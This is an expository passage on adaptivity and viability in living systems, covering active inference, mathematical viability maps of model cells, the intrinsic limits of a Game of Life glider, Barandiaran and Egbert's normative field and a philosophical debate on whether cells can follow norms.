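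Regulation also happens in phases. The regulator is idle until a change in conditions sets it off, then it alters what the system does, and the system carries on in the new way. A single snapshot cannot show this sequence. Bacteria tumble even when nothing is wrong, so we cannot tell from a picture of a tumbling bacterium whether the sugar level had just fallen. We would need to watch many tumbles and check whether they are more frequent when the level is falling than when it is rising. Seeing an idle regulator is not evidence against adaptivity, because it may have nothing to correct.

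### Mere and adaptive active inference

Some theorists have tried to use neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle to state mathematically how a living thing differs from a merely stable one. The principle describes a lasting system as one that keeps returning to states that are probable for its kind. A fish, for example, is usually in water. The "surprise" of a sensory state s is defined as −ln p(s), so improbable states have high surprise. A system cannot usually calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, the free energy F = −ln p(s) + D, where D measures the mismatch between the estimate of the outside world implied by the system's internal state and the best estimate available from its senses. Since D is never negative, F is never less than the surprise, so keeping F low also keeps the surprise low.

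This description fits far too many things. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) discusses two pendulum clocks that hang from the same movable beam and come to swing in time. Each clock's motion carries information about the other's, so one can describe each clock as inferring what the other is doing. The paper calls this "mere active inference". The clocks cannot change how they relate to each other, for instance by moving to a different beam.

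In "adaptive active inference", by contrast, a system selects among possible actions according to the free energy it expects from each. To choose whether to walk into a river or stay away, an animal that cannot swim needs a model of what would happen in either case, because it cannot try both. Kirchhoff and colleagues connect this ability with Di Paolo's adaptivity, and Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) develop the connection in *The Problem of Meaning*. They divide the value of a course of action into how well its expected results match the agent's preferences and how much the agent would learn from it.

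The clocks are a good example of stability without adaptivity, but adaptive active inference differs from Di Paolo's definition by requiring more in some ways and less in others. It seems to require more because Di Paolo's definition mentions only distinguishing tendencies and acting on them. A bacterium can do this by comparing the present sugar level with an earlier one, without working out the results of several alternatives. Kiverstein and colleagues cite a simulation in which an agent learned to follow a chemical gradient by minimizing expected free energy. The simulation shows that such an agent can steer as a bacterium does, but not that bacteria work this way.

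Minimizing expected free energy also requires less than adaptivity does, because an agent that minimizes it may still head straight for its viability boundary. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe an animal with no expectations about water, which could enter the river to find out what it is like, and drown. In their example, natural selection later gives its relatives the expectation that creatures like them are not found in water. Those relatives would be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense with respect to the river, but the first animal would not, even though it also chose actions by their expected free energy.

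Kiverstein and colleagues report a more basic objection from critics, who argue that the mathematics holds only if the influences between a system and its environment are symmetrical, which would exclude the asymmetry that makes the diver an agent. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that it is too early to call the two approaches incompatible, but they concede that some of the models they need have not been built yet. For now, the distinction is less useful as a test than as a warning that we can describe a system as avoiding improbable states even when nothing in it selects what to do.

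### What the definition leaves open

Barandiaran and Egbert consider Di Paolo's definition perhaps the most complete available, but point out several ambiguities that make adaptivity hard to measure. One is how close to the boundary a state must be to count as close enough. The example of the 57°C cell suggests measuring closeness in time. If the water warms by r degrees a minute and the cell needs t minutes to escape, the cell must respond before its temperature reaches 57 − rt. A cell that needs two minutes must respond by 55°C if the water warms by 1°C a minute, but by 49°C if it warms by 4°C a minute, so no fixed distance from the boundary is right for both cases. Barandiaran and Egbert instead measure the danger by how much the surroundings would have to improve for the system to recover.

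They also ask how to define tendencies and velocities. This is difficult partly because a tendency depends on the time scale. A bacterium heading towards sugar often swims the wrong way for a moment, so its tendency over a tenth of a second can be the opposite of its tendency over a minute. A system can also improve in one respect while getting worse in another. If the thirsty animal from the earlier sections stops to eat, it moves away from starvation but closer to dying of thirst, and the second tendency is the one that matters.

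Their remaining questions are whether there are different types of boundary and whether a system can cross one repeatedly. They reproduce the usual diagram of a viability region, in which one path leaves the region and comes back. That path is impossible if the boundary marks death. The boundary might instead mark the point at which a defence starts, or the edge of a zone in which the system will die unless conditions change. An experimenter has to decide which of these the boundary represents before counting a crossing as a failure.

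### The checks in order

With these points settled for a particular system, the checks run as follows, with the commonest mistake at each.

1. Fix what the system is, and keep to that choice throughout. The commonest mistake is to switch systems halfway, for example by crediting a kitten with the warmth that its mother regulates.
2. Find the limits beyond which the system no longer exists. People often mistake a target or an inner limit for one of these, although the system can miss it and carry on.
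3. Test whether the system monitors its course, by comparing cases in which its present state is the same but its tendency differs. The usual error is to infer monitoring from survival, which may be due to robustness or luck.
4. Test whether it regulates its course, by blocking the response and exposing the system to the same threat. It is easy to count any change in behaviour as regulation without checking that the change keeps the system away from the limit.
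5. Ask where the limits come from. The temptation is to assume that a limit is the system's own because the system tracks it well, when a designer may have set it.

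## Finding the boundary between persistence and breakdown

In the example of the cell that bursts above 57°C, the limit was given, but nobody who studies a real cell starts with such a number. Most researchers choose a few variables that seem to matter and set thresholds on them, guided by experiments. These limits are extrinsic, because the modeller adds them to the equations that describe the system. A limit is intrinsic if it follows from the system's own organization, so an investigator could in principle derive it by working out which conditions would destroy that organization. Nearly all models of cells use extrinsic limits, even though the limits of real cells are intrinsic.

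### Thresholds in models of cells

McShaffrey and colleagues reviewed how computational biologists represent the death of a cell and found almost no consistency. In some tumour models, tissue dies where oxygen falls below a critical level. In a simulation of *E. coli* colonies exposed to antibiotics, a bacterium dies when a hole in its membrane grows past a certain size. Models of apoptosis, the process by which a cell dismantles itself, often have no threshold. Modellers treat the cell as dead if the model settles into a state where the dismantling enzymes are present. A cell is certainly dead when these enzymes have cut up all of their target, but this doesn't settle whether it is dead when they have cut up half. Some cells that start to dismantle themselves recover.

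Models of many cells tend to be more explicit about when a cell dies, because the simulation has to continue afterward and the program needs a rule for when to remove the cell. Someone who models a single chemical pathway doesn't have to decide whether the cell is alive.

The main argument for thresholds is that no alternative yet works for real cells. Nobody can simulate a whole cell from its molecules up, and anyone who could would still have to decide which of its processes are essential. Experimenters face a similar problem because they measure signs of death rather than death itself. In *Methods for Measuring Viability and Evaluating Viability Indicators*, Egbert and Pérez-Mercader (2018) use information theory to judge such signs. They define a good indicator as a measurable quantity that varies with a system's viability, so that we can use it to predict or influence whether the system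 will last.

### From thresholds to a map of survival

Once the thresholds are set, finding out which states inside them are safe takes further work. McShaffrey and Beer developed viability space decomposition to do this. They count states exactly at a threshold as part of the viability region, and their equations of motion apply only inside that region.

An organism at the viability boundary may be moving back into the viable region, so McShaffrey and Beer define death as reaching the boundary with outward velocity. If F(x) is the velocity at state x, and n is an arrow that points straight out of the region, the condition is F(x) · n > 0. Suppose the thirsty animal from the earlier sections has just reached its minimum of water. Its food is falling by 1 unit an hour and its water by 2, so F = (−1, −2). The outward arrow points towards less water, so n = (0, −1). The product is 2, and the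 animal dies. If it were drinking fast enough to gain 3 units of water an hour, the product would be −3 and it would live.

When a state meets the condition for death, the model drops the organism's variables and continues with only the environment's. McShaffrey and Beer call a starting state asymptotically viable if the organism never meets this condition, and transiently viable if it meets the condition after a finite time. The thirsty animal three hours from the nearest pond was in a transiently viable state. Barandiaran and Egbert divide the states of their model cell in a similar way.

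Researchers who study equations like these usually look for a stable resting state, one to which the system returns after a small disturbance. An organism heading for such a state can still die on the way if its path crosses the viability boundary.

The simplest of McShaffrey and Beer's three worked models shows how this happens. The model cell contains two kinds of molecule, in amounts M₁ and M₂. Each helps to make the other out of food, and each decays. With their values for the food supply and the reaction rates, the equations are:

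dM₁/dt = 1.12 × M₂³/(64 + M₂³) − 0.05 M₁

dM₂/dt = 0.24 × M₁³/(64 + M₁³) − 0.05 M₂

In each equation, the first term is production, which rises with the amount of the other molecule and then levels off. The second term is decay. The cell dies if either amount falls below 0.1. It also dies if their sum exceeds 20, because it then takes in too much water and bursts.

The cell has a stable resting state at M₁ = 13.8 and M₂ = 4.7, a total of 18.5, which is under the limit of 20. Suppose a cell starts with M₁ = 9 and M₂ = 10, a total of 19. According to the equations, M₁ at first grows by about 0.60 per unit of time and M₂ shrinks by about 0.28, so the total rises. It reaches 20 after about three and a half units of time, and the cell bursts. Without the upper limit, the total would peak and then fall back to 18.5.

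McShaffrey and Beer separate the cells that burst from those that survive by looking along the upper limit. At some points the total is rising, so a cell dies at once. At others the total is falling, so the cell moves back inside. Between them is a point, at M₁ = 14.836 and M₂ = 5.164, where M₁ grows exactly as fast as M₂ shrinks. A cell that reaches this point touches the limit and then goes on to the resting state. Tracing its path backwards in time gives a curve through the viability region, which McShaffrey and Beer call a mortality manifold. Cells that start on one side of the curve burst, and cells that start on the other side just miss the limit. In a model with three variables the manifold would be a surface, and the same construction works in principle for any number of variables.

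Another curve separates the surviving cells from those that run out of molecules. It consists of the paths that lead to an unstable balance point at about M₁ = 4.0 and M₂ = 2.4. Below this curve, the two molecules cannot sustain each other's production, and both dwindle. Standard methods find curves of this kind but not mortality manifolds, because those depend on paths that graze a viability boundary, which standard methods do not include.

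McShaffrey and Beer compared their map with simulations from a million starting states, and it accounted for every region the simulations had found. In their second model, where the cell can also swim between two food sources, the map included two thin regions of death near the lower limits that the simulations had missed. This is a good reason to work out the dividing surfaces instead of relying on samples alone, which can easily miss small regions where the organism dies.

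The map's accuracy still depends on the thresholds. If the modeller lowered the bursting limit from 20 to 18, the resting state would lie outside the viability region, and almost every cell would die. The lower limits matter much less. Cells that fall below 0.1 are already on their way to zero, so a limit of 0.05 would only postpone their deaths. A modeller who is unsure of a threshold can move it and see whether the outcomes change.

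The division into lasting and doomed states also assumes that nothing happens at random. If disturbances are random, an unlucky run will eventually push any organism over the boundary, so every state is transiently viable and we can only compare expected lifespans. McShaffrey and Beer report early work suggesting that, if the noise is not too strong, each mortality manifold blurs into a band across which the expected lifespan changes steeply. In models with many variables, these manifolds are difficult to compute even when we know they exist.

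### What control could still achieve

A map of this kind shows what will happen to an organism that follows fixed equations. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory for systems with choices. Given a set of acceptable states, what he called the viability kernel consists of those from which at least one course of action would keep the system inside the set forever. For example, a car that is still on the road is outside the kernel if it is too close to a bend to brake or turn in time.

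Himeoka, Horiguchi and Kobayashi (2024), in *A theoretical basis for cell deaths*, apply a related idea to metabolism. They choose some representative living states, such as those of a steadily growing bacterium, and call a state dead if no adjustment of the cell's enzymes or external nutrients could return the cell to any of them. They named the boundary of the dead states after the Sanzu River, which separates the living from the dead in Japanese Buddhism.

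Himeoka and colleagues model a simple cell that gets its energy from sugar and stores it in a molecule called ATP. The cell uses one ATP to take in a food molecule and another to convert it, and then produces three. A cell with almost no ATP cannot supply the first two, so it stays depleted. The researchers let the enzyme activities vary freely over time and searched for a way back to the active state. They found a region of states with no way back, which includes the depleted state. Their search allowed the reactions to change direction up to four times. Within that limit, its approximations could include a route that doesn't exist but could not miss a real one, so the researchers did not wrongly classify any cell in the region as dead.

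The dead region exists because enzymes can change the speed of a reaction but not its direction. If the model allowed negative enzyme activities, which are physically impossible, the cell could return to a living state from any other state. Although this constraint comes from chemistry, the modeller still has to choose the representative living states.

Himeoka and colleagues compare their definition with a common laboratory test, in which a biologist spreads bacteria on a plate of nutrient jelly and counts those that form colonies as alive. A dormant spore is alive by their definition because it can grow again. The definition might also clarify a dispute about bacteria that seem to be alive but do not grow in culture. If some treatment would restart their growth, they are alive by this definition, even though the usual plate does not provide that treatment.

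But the definition can count a cell as alive when it could not actually recover, because it assumes that the cell has unlimited time and can find and carry out any adjustment that would save it. A real cell may have no mechanism for making the adjustment. The definition can also count a cell as dead while its metabolism is still as active as a healthy cell's. McShaffrey and Beer would call such a cell dying if it is still within its limits. Their usage is more convenient for testing adaptivity, since a dying organism can still register what is happening to it.

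### Deriving the limits of a glider

Aubin's approach, like that of Himeoka and colleagues, requires someone to specify a set of good states first. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) try to derive such a set from a system's organization. They use the glider in the Game of Life because it is simple enough for exact calculation.

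The Game of Life is a cellular automaton invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each square of a grid is either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A square that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. A glider is a pattern made up of five on-squares and the layer of off-squares around them. It changes shape as it travels diagonally across the grid. The rules apply only to individual squares, and a glider exists only as long as the squares keep re-creating the pattern.

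The derivation starts with processes, each of which determines whether the middle square of a three-by-three block turns on, turns off, stays on or stays off. The result then forms part of the blocks on which neighbouring processes act at the next step. Beer and colleagues draw a link from one process to another wherever the first helps to enable the second. At the glider's edge, some squares in a block belong to the surroundings and could be on or off, so they use partial processes, each covering all the cases that fit the known squares. The resulting network contains 352 processes and 5,912 links. Of these processes, 32 have incoming links but no outgoing ones, because they concern squares that the glider leaves behind as it moves. The other 320 form a closed network, comparable to the loop between a cell's membrane and its metabolism.

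The network records which processes depend on which, but not where they are. Beer and colleagues treat recovering the layout as a jigsaw puzzle. Each process fixes the relative positions of nine squares, and each link restricts how two of these blocks can fit together. An algorithm joins overlapping blocks until no more will fit. This produces sixteen arrangements, which correspond to the sixteen forms a glider can take. There are two basic shapes, and each can face in four directions and has a mirror image.

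Beer and colleagues then simplify the network into an interaction graph. They replace each arrangement with the form of the glider that produces it, and merge the links from one form to another into a single arrow. Each arrow stands for a class of surroundings that turn the first form into the second and leave the glider intact. There are six such classes. If a glider meets surroundings that fit none of its arrows, it falls apart.

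The last step is to find the boundary. Beer and colleagues consider the glider together with two layers of surrounding squares, 78 squares in all. They need the second layer because the glider moves into the first, and what happens in the first layer depends partly on the second. Since each square can be on or off, there are 2⁷⁸ configurations, or about 3 × 10²³. They fall into three groups:

| Configurations | Number | Place in the glider's viability space |
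|---|---|---|
| A central glider that survives the next step | about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | interior of the viability region |
| A central glider that perishes at the next step | about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | viability boundary |
| No central glider | about 3.0 × 10²³ | outside the viability region |

For every arrangement of its surroundings in which the glider survives the next step, there are about 785 in which it is destroyed. This ratio gives every arrangement equal weight, so it does not measure the glider's odds of survival. For example, a glider in an otherwise empty grid survives every step.

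In the model with two molecules, the boundary was a thin edge, and a cell on it might move out, move back in or graze it. The glider's boundary contains far more configurations than its interior, and by definition all of them lead to destruction at the next step. A modeller who sets thresholds fixes the list of essential variables in advance, whereas the squares that the glider's survival depends on change from one step to the next and include squares in its surroundings. Beer and colleagues add that the glider cannot sense the outer layer, which raises the separate question of whether a system has to sense its own limits.

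The main advantage of the derivation is that it has no arbitrary thresholds like 0.1 or 20. But Beer and colleagues concede that the result still depends partly on the observer. They count the glider as lost if anything disrupts its organization, even briefly. Someone who thought that a glider survives if it falls apart and immediately re-forms would draw the boundary elsewhere. An investigator must therefore still define the system, which is the first check, before the rules of the grid can determine the rest.

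A glider is also a poor model of a living thing in some respects. Beer and colleagues regard it as precarious because it can break up into the squares from which it emerged. But an undisturbed glider persists without taking in matter or energy, so it probably fails Di Paolo and Thompson's stricter standard for precariousness. The glider shows that an investigator can derive limits from an organization, but not whether the same method would work for a system that has to keep taking in matter and energy.

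Beer and colleagues expect the procedure to extend easily to other patterns in the Game of Life and to similar grids. Continuous chemistry is harder because its processes blend into one another and cannot be counted separately. For real cells, researchers have only suggestive evidence about where intrinsic limits lie. McShaffrey and colleagues cite work suggesting that a dormant yeast cell dies as it loses the ability to express its genes, or use them to make proteins and other products. This would make sense if gene expression were part of the network that keeps the cell going. But neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, can expel their DNA to trap microbes and stay active for a while afterwards, so a criterion that works for yeast may fail for other kinds of cell.

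### Measuring viability without a boundary

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure a system's "degree of existence" by how concentrated its probability is on a few states, without drawing a boundary. They define viability as V = Σ p(x) log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at a given time. This is the negative of the system's Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. With base-2 logarithms, a system certain to be in one particular state has V = 0, the highest possible value, and a system equally likely to be in any of eight states has V = −3.

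The reason for this choice is that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a system's matter keep it going. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. Nobody could list the living arrangements, but we can still conclude that a system has to keep its entropy low to have a good chance of staying alive. For example, if a system is equally likely to be in any of a thousand states and only ten are viable, its chance of being alive is at most 1 per cent, whichever ten they are.

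Low entropy does not guarantee survival, however. If every bacterium in a flask ended up in exactly the same dead state, V would be 0. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that the measure does not track identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. They considered using the probability that the system is in a viable state, which is closer to what we want to know, but that would again require saying which states are viable. They also considered the system's distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which all net flows of energy and matter have stopped, but many systems that exchange energy with their surroundings have no such state.

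Kolchinsky and Wolpert use V to measure how much a system's survival depends on information about its surroundings. They imagine scrambling the match between the system and its surroundings, then compare V with its value when the match is intact. Rocks moved from one field to another are no more likely to crumble within a year. Hurricanes moved to a different stretch of warm ocean are about as likely to last the next hour. But birds that remember where they have hidden food are more likely to die if they are moved to random places. The fall in V measures how much the birds' knowledge of the forest helps keep them alive.

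This comparison could help with the third and fourth checks for adaptivity, because it separates systems that use information to survive from those that are merely robust. It is less useful for finding limits, because V describes a spread of probable states rather than an individual, so it cannot be used to measure how close a particular bird is to starving. Although the same formula applies to rocks, birds and cities, the scientist also chooses the measure, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert stress. They hope that someone may eventually derive a viability function from the dynamics of a system and its environment.

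### Signs of a misplaced boundary

If a modeller draws the viability boundary too tightly, organisms will cross it and recover. Biologists used to think a cell was committed to apoptosis once the outer membranes of its mitochondria, the structures that supply most of its energy, became porous. Later work showed that a cell can recover if enough mitochondria survive to sustain its metabolism and repopulate it. The supposed point of no return was at most a limit inside the true boundary, like the temperature at which a dog starts to pant. Dormant organisms can lead to the same error. A threshold on metabolic activity would count many spores as dead, but some of them revive when conditions improve.

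A boundary that is too loose is harder to detect, because a dead cell does nothing to show that the model is wrong. Waiting until the cell has disappeared can put the time of death far too late, as McShaffrey and colleagues point out. In necrosis, an uncontrolled form of cell death, the metabolism collapses and the cell swells, bursts and may later calcify. Researchers disagree about where in this sequence the cell dies. Trying to rescue cells at each stage would help narrow this down. If no known treatment works after a certain stage, the cell is at least doomed by then, though it may have died earlier or may still be dying.

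The boundary may also leave out a variable. The yeast cell from the first section has plenty of glucose but no other nutrients. A modeller who tracked only glucose would place it well inside its limits, even though it will die. If two cells have the same values for every variable in the model and live in the same conditions, but only one survives, either chance made the difference or the model lacks something that matters. The experimenter can look for another measurement that differed between the two cells before one died. If it also predicts which of the next hundred cells will die, it probably belongs in the model.

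## A worked example with a model cell

Barandiaran and Egbert designed a model cell simple enough to work through with a pocket calculator. The rates of its reactions determine the point at which it can no longer sustain itself, so nobody has to choose it. Earlier modellers had usually covered only half of the problem. Some took an animal's limits as given and studied how it stays within them, while others studied how a metabolism produces limits but left out behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert describe the two halves with a distinction from the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem between norm-establishing processes, which determine what is good or bad for a system, and norm-following behaviour, which conforms to those norms.

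### The chemistry

The model lumps together all the chemicals in the cell's self-producing network as A, and all the food and energy that the network needs as F. Two units of A can turn one unit of F into a third unit of A, and this reaction can also run backwards. A also decays into waste that has no further effect. If A and F stand for concentrations, A changes at this rate:

dA/dt = −k_b A³/6 + k_f F A²/2 − k_d A

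The first term is the backward reaction, the second is growth and the third is decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set k_b to 0.45 and the other two constants to 1, which gives:

dA/dt = −0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A

Growth depends on the square of A, so it is weak when A is scarce, and decay wins. With more A, growth can overtake decay if there is enough food. At very high levels the backward reaction wins, because it depends on the cube of A. Here are the rates for four cells at two food levels:

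| A | Rate of change at F = 1.0 | Rate of change at F = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.575 | −0.375 |
| 2 | −0.600 | +0.200 |
| 5 | −1.875 | +3.125 |
| 8 | −14.400 | −1.600 |

At F = 1.4 the rate changes sign between 1 and 2 and again between 5 and 8, so A must have a resting point in each gap. To find them, we set the rate to zero and divide by A, which leaves a quadratic equation with these solutions:

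A = (0.5F ± √(0.25F² − 0.3)) / 0.15

At F = 1.4 the solutions are about 1.76 and 7.57. A cell at 7.57 returns there after a small disturbance. The lower value is a tipping point, since a cell just above it grows towards 7.57 and a cell just below it shrinks towards zero. Zero is also a stable resting point, because a cell with no A cannot make more.

The formula has no solution when F is below √1.2, or about 1.095, because 0.25F² is then less than 0.3. (Barandiaran and Egbert give 1.09.) With less food than that, every cell shrinks towards zero, however much A it starts with.

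A cell with A = 5 and F = 1.0 has terms of −9.375, +12.5 and −5, so A is falling at a rate of 1.875. The cell is alive and has plenty of A, but it is dying. If F rises to 1.4, the growth term becomes 17.5 and the total becomes +3.125, so A rises towards 7.57.

A much smaller rise would also save it. At F = 1.1, A still falls at first, at a rate of 0.625, but it stops falling when it reaches 4. To tell whether a cell is dying, we therefore have to know where A's fall will end, not just whether A is falling now.

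### Five regions and a field

The viability region of this model contains every state in which A is above zero. Barandiaran and Egbert divide this region according to what will happen to the cell.

In the adapted region, which they usually call the viable region, the cell survives if its food supply stays the same. This region contains the states above the tipping point for each food level. The tipping point is 3.33 at F = 1.1, 1.76 at F = 1.4 and 1.09 at F = 2, so a cell can survive with less A where there is more food. Unlike a fixed limit such as 57°C, the edge of the adapted region depends on both the cell and its surroundings.

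A cell in the precarious region, such as the cell with A = 5 and F = 1.0, is alive but will die unless its food supply improves. A cell can cross the edge between the two regions repeatedly without dying.

In the terminal region, the cell is still alive but no possible change in its food supply will save it. The equation alone does not produce this region, because even a cell with A = 0.1 would start to grow if F suddenly rose above about 20. Barandiaran and Egbert therefore assume that something in the cell limits how fast F can rise, such as how quickly food can pass through the membrane. This is reasonable for cells, but the modeller has to supply the value of the limit.

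The model also simplifies death. In the equation, A keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, Barandiaran (2025) conceded that a real cell would probably die much earlier, for instance when it could no longer repair its membrane fast enough. The model's moment of death is therefore a convenient approximation, although the edge of the adapted region does follow from the chemistry.

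To measure how much trouble a precarious cell is in, Barandiaran and Egbert introduce the normative field. For each precarious state, it gives the smallest steady rise in food that would bring the cell back to the adapted region in time. We can estimate it by advancing the equation in small steps. For the cell with A = 5 and F = 1.0, a rise of 0.03 per unit of time is enough, and A falls to about 3.5 before recovering. A rise of 0.01 is too slow, and the cell dies. The value of the field at this point is therefore between 0.01 and 0.03.

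A cell with A = 2 and the same amount of food needs its food to rise much faster if it is to survive. A rise of 0.1 per unit of time is too slow, but 0.3 is enough. If the membrane could not let food in faster than 0.1 per unit of time, the cell would already be in the terminal region.

Both cells are alive, and both will die if nothing changes, so the all-or-nothing norm of self-production cannot rank them. The field can rank them because one needs a much faster improvement than the other, and this gives the model degrees of better and worse.

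Barandiaran explains why the field measures a steady rise rather than the amount of food needed at once. A hungry animal need not eat its fill immediately, but it must start eating soon enough. If the norm required only that the animal be fed before it was too late, we could not criticize anything the animal did until the last moment.

The field is zero throughout the adapted region, where the cell needs no improvement. A cell with A = 5 survives at F = 1.4, and at F = 2 it survives and grows larger, but the field is zero at both points and so does not rank one above the other. This illustrates Barrett's complaint about enactive norms.

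Some organisms may have no safe states. Barandiaran considers a version of the model in which a cell that eats too much bursts. Suppose it bursts when A reaches 3. The stable resting points in the original equation are all above 3.6, so a cell with enough food to grow would burst before reaching one, and a cell with less food would starve. The cell could survive only by moving back and forth between richer and poorer surroundings. Barandiaran and Egbert allow for such cases by counting a change as a rescue if it turns one dangerous tendency into the opposite one.

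### Adding movement

So far, the cell's food supply has changed only because somebody changed it. Barandiaran and Egbert next let the cell swim. In the simpler of their two versions, it heads straight for the place where food is most concentrated. The food level is F = 2e^(−x²), where x is the distance from this peak, and the cell moves at a speed of 0.1x. Its food supply therefore rises at this rate:

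dF/dt = 0.2F × ln(2/F)

At F = 1.0 this is about 0.139 per unit of time. The cell with A = 5 needs no more than 0.03, so it easily gets back to the adapted region and ends up at the peak, with A at about 12.2. The cell with A = 2 swims in the same direction at the same speed but dies on the way. It would have survived if it could have jumped straight to the peak, where the tipping point is only 1.09.

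The precarious region divides into an adaptive region, from which the cell's own behaviour can save it, and a futile region, from which it cannot. The cell with A = 5 starts in the adaptive region and the cell with A = 2 in the futile region. Unlike the terminal region, the futile region depends on how the cell moves and how the food is laid out, so a fast enough swimmer could escape from a state that is futile for a slow one.

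The other version imitates the swimming and tumbling of *E. coli* on a flat surface, with food concentrated around one point. After each tumble, the cell must swim straight briefly before it can tumble again. It compares food levels every 0.01 units of time, with a random error added, so it sometimes turns away from food or carries on in the wrong direction.

Barandiaran and Egbert show three typical runs of 500 steps, with cells that start at different distances from the peak. Two of the cells survive. One starts in the precarious region, swims towards the food for a while and then moves away. It turns round again and reaches the adapted region, but soon wanders out, then returns and stays. This cell would have died if it had not been able to swim.

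The third cell drifts slightly away from the food at first. By the time it is heading the right way, A is down to about 2, and food does not rise fast enough to save it. It enters the terminal region while still moving towards the food. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such cells survive, but they show that a cell can die while moving towards food and can survive after moving away from it.

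### Erring and recovering

Barandiaran and Egbert call behaviour norm-following if its effect on the food supply correlates positively with the normative field. Behaviour goes against the norm if the correlation is negative and is neutral if there is no correlation, although a precarious cell that remains neutral will die.

By this definition, the cell that died was following the norm at the end, but too slowly to survive. The cell that wandered survived even though it went against the norm twice. Its second mistake began only when it left the adapted region, because the field is zero inside. A cell can therefore be wrong and still be alive to correct its course, which self-production alone did not allow for.

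Barandiaran later turned this distinction into three kinds of failure. A trait is subfunctional if it works in the right direction but too slowly, like the swimming of the cell that died. It is malfunctional if it works against the organism's needs or has no consistent relation to them, as when the other cell swam away from food. It is nonfunctional if it does nothing when it is needed. A body that is getting too cold, for example, might warm itself too slowly, cool itself further or not respond at all.

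Barandiaran offers this as an alternative to an account by Saborido, Moreno and Mossio, who hold that a part malfunctions only when a regulator signals a change in how the part should work and the part does not make the change. Their example is a coronary artery that fails to widen when the body prepares to run. Barandiaran objects that, on this account, neither an artery that had become too narrow even for a resting body nor a nervous system that failed to signal the change would count as malfunctioning. With the normative field, both can count as failures, because both leave the body short of what it needs to avoid breaking down.

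An investigator cannot tell from the field alone which part is at fault. If too little food reaches a cell's metabolism, the membrane may be absorbing it too slowly or the cell may be swimming badly. Barandiaran suggests varying each part within its realistic range in a simulation to see which change would restore the supply. If faster absorption would restore it and the membrane is capable of that, the membrane is a good candidate. The investigator can then look for what is slowing absorption, such as a chemical that blocks the membrane's channels.

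### A norm that exists only as what would happen

Barandiaran and Egbert stress that the norms in their model are virtual. Nothing in the cell's present state contains the information that it needs a rise of between 0.01 and 0.03. We get this range by comparing what would happen to the cell under different conditions. Similarly, the weight at which a bridge would collapse is a fact about the bridge even if no load ever reaches it, but it does not hold the bridge up or push it down.

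The norm therefore has no effect on the cell. The chemistry and the swimming account for everything the cell does, and the swimming responds only to food, not to A. Barandiaran argues that norms can still help to explain why a living thing exists. A heart keeps an animal alive by pumping blood, and the requirement that it pump blood is not a further cause. But the requirement helps to explain why the animal exists, because the animal would not be there if its heart had not met it. This seems right, but it also means that working out a cell's normative field does not show that anything in the cell registers it.

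The model is also limited by having only two variables. In a real organism, several needs can change at once, and precarious states may separate one adapted region from another. Barandiaran and Egbert admit that even finding the field might be difficult in such a case. A state that looks safe can also depend on a lot of lower-level activity. A resting animal may be in no danger as a whole, but only because its heart and lungs keep correcting for small disturbances.

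The model's reactions also never change, whereas animals gradually exposed to a poison can come to tolerate doses that would once have killed them. Changes in their bodies have shifted their norms. A fuller model would let the cell alter its metabolism or membrane, and the regions would then move during its life.

Barandiaran and Egbert also doubt that their cell is a proper individual, since a single reaction that promotes itself is much simpler than a living organization. The model is better seen as an illustration of what norms set by a metabolism would look like than as a minimal living thing.

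### Whether a cell can be wrong

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, argue that it is a mistake to call any of this normative. They think that enactivists confuse norms with dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, but it does not follow a rule in doing so. In their main example, a heavy smoker is disposed to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. His doctor tells him to stop, and he does, although the urge remains. A norm has held back his disposition. They find nothing comparable in a bacterium, which has only its dispositions, and they ask who could correct it.

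Heras-Escribano and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to add 2. The pupil does well with small numbers, but goes from 1000 to 1004 and insists that he is doing the same as before. If his own way of continuing determined the rule, he could never be wrong, and it would make no sense to call him right either. They conclude that a norm needs shared community standards, and that a person can follow a norm only after others have corrected them.

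A later version of the argument, *Enactivism, action and normativity* (Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, 2015), makes clear that this does not rule out following a rule alone. Someone who invents a card game, plays it twice and forgets it can still have been following its rules, because another person could in principle have learned the game and noticed a mistake. But the player must be able to tell what seems right from what is right. Heras-Escribano and colleagues believe we acquire this ability by taking part in social practices.

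They do not deny that a cell's behaviour can be directed at a goal, or that it can succeed or fail, but they deny that success and failure are enough for a norm. They also claim that, without a norm, we cannot distinguish a failure due to the cell's behaviour from one due to a hostile environment.

The model gives a good reason to reject this last claim. The cell with A = 2 and F = 1.0 dies even if it swims straight towards the food, so its direction is not the cause. A cell with A = 5 at the same spot survives if it swims towards the food and dies if it swims away. An investigator can tell the two kinds of failure apart by keeping the surroundings the same and changing how the cell moves.

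The standard also does not depend on the investigator's preferences. If A decayed half as fast, the cell with A = 5 and F = 1.0 would grow at a rate of 0.625 and would not need more food. This change in the cell's chemistry would change what counts as a failure without any community agreeing to it.

The demand that a rule-follower be able to recognize its own mistakes is harder to answer. The model cell turns when its food supply falls, but it cannot notice that a turn was wrong. Barandiaran replies, in effect, that this is the wrong sort of norm. Following Kant, he treats norms as conditions that make the organism's existence possible. A cell must find food in the sense that it could not go on existing otherwise. Heras-Escribano and colleagues would probably answer that this is only another fact about the cell, since they hold that norms cannot be grounded in facts.

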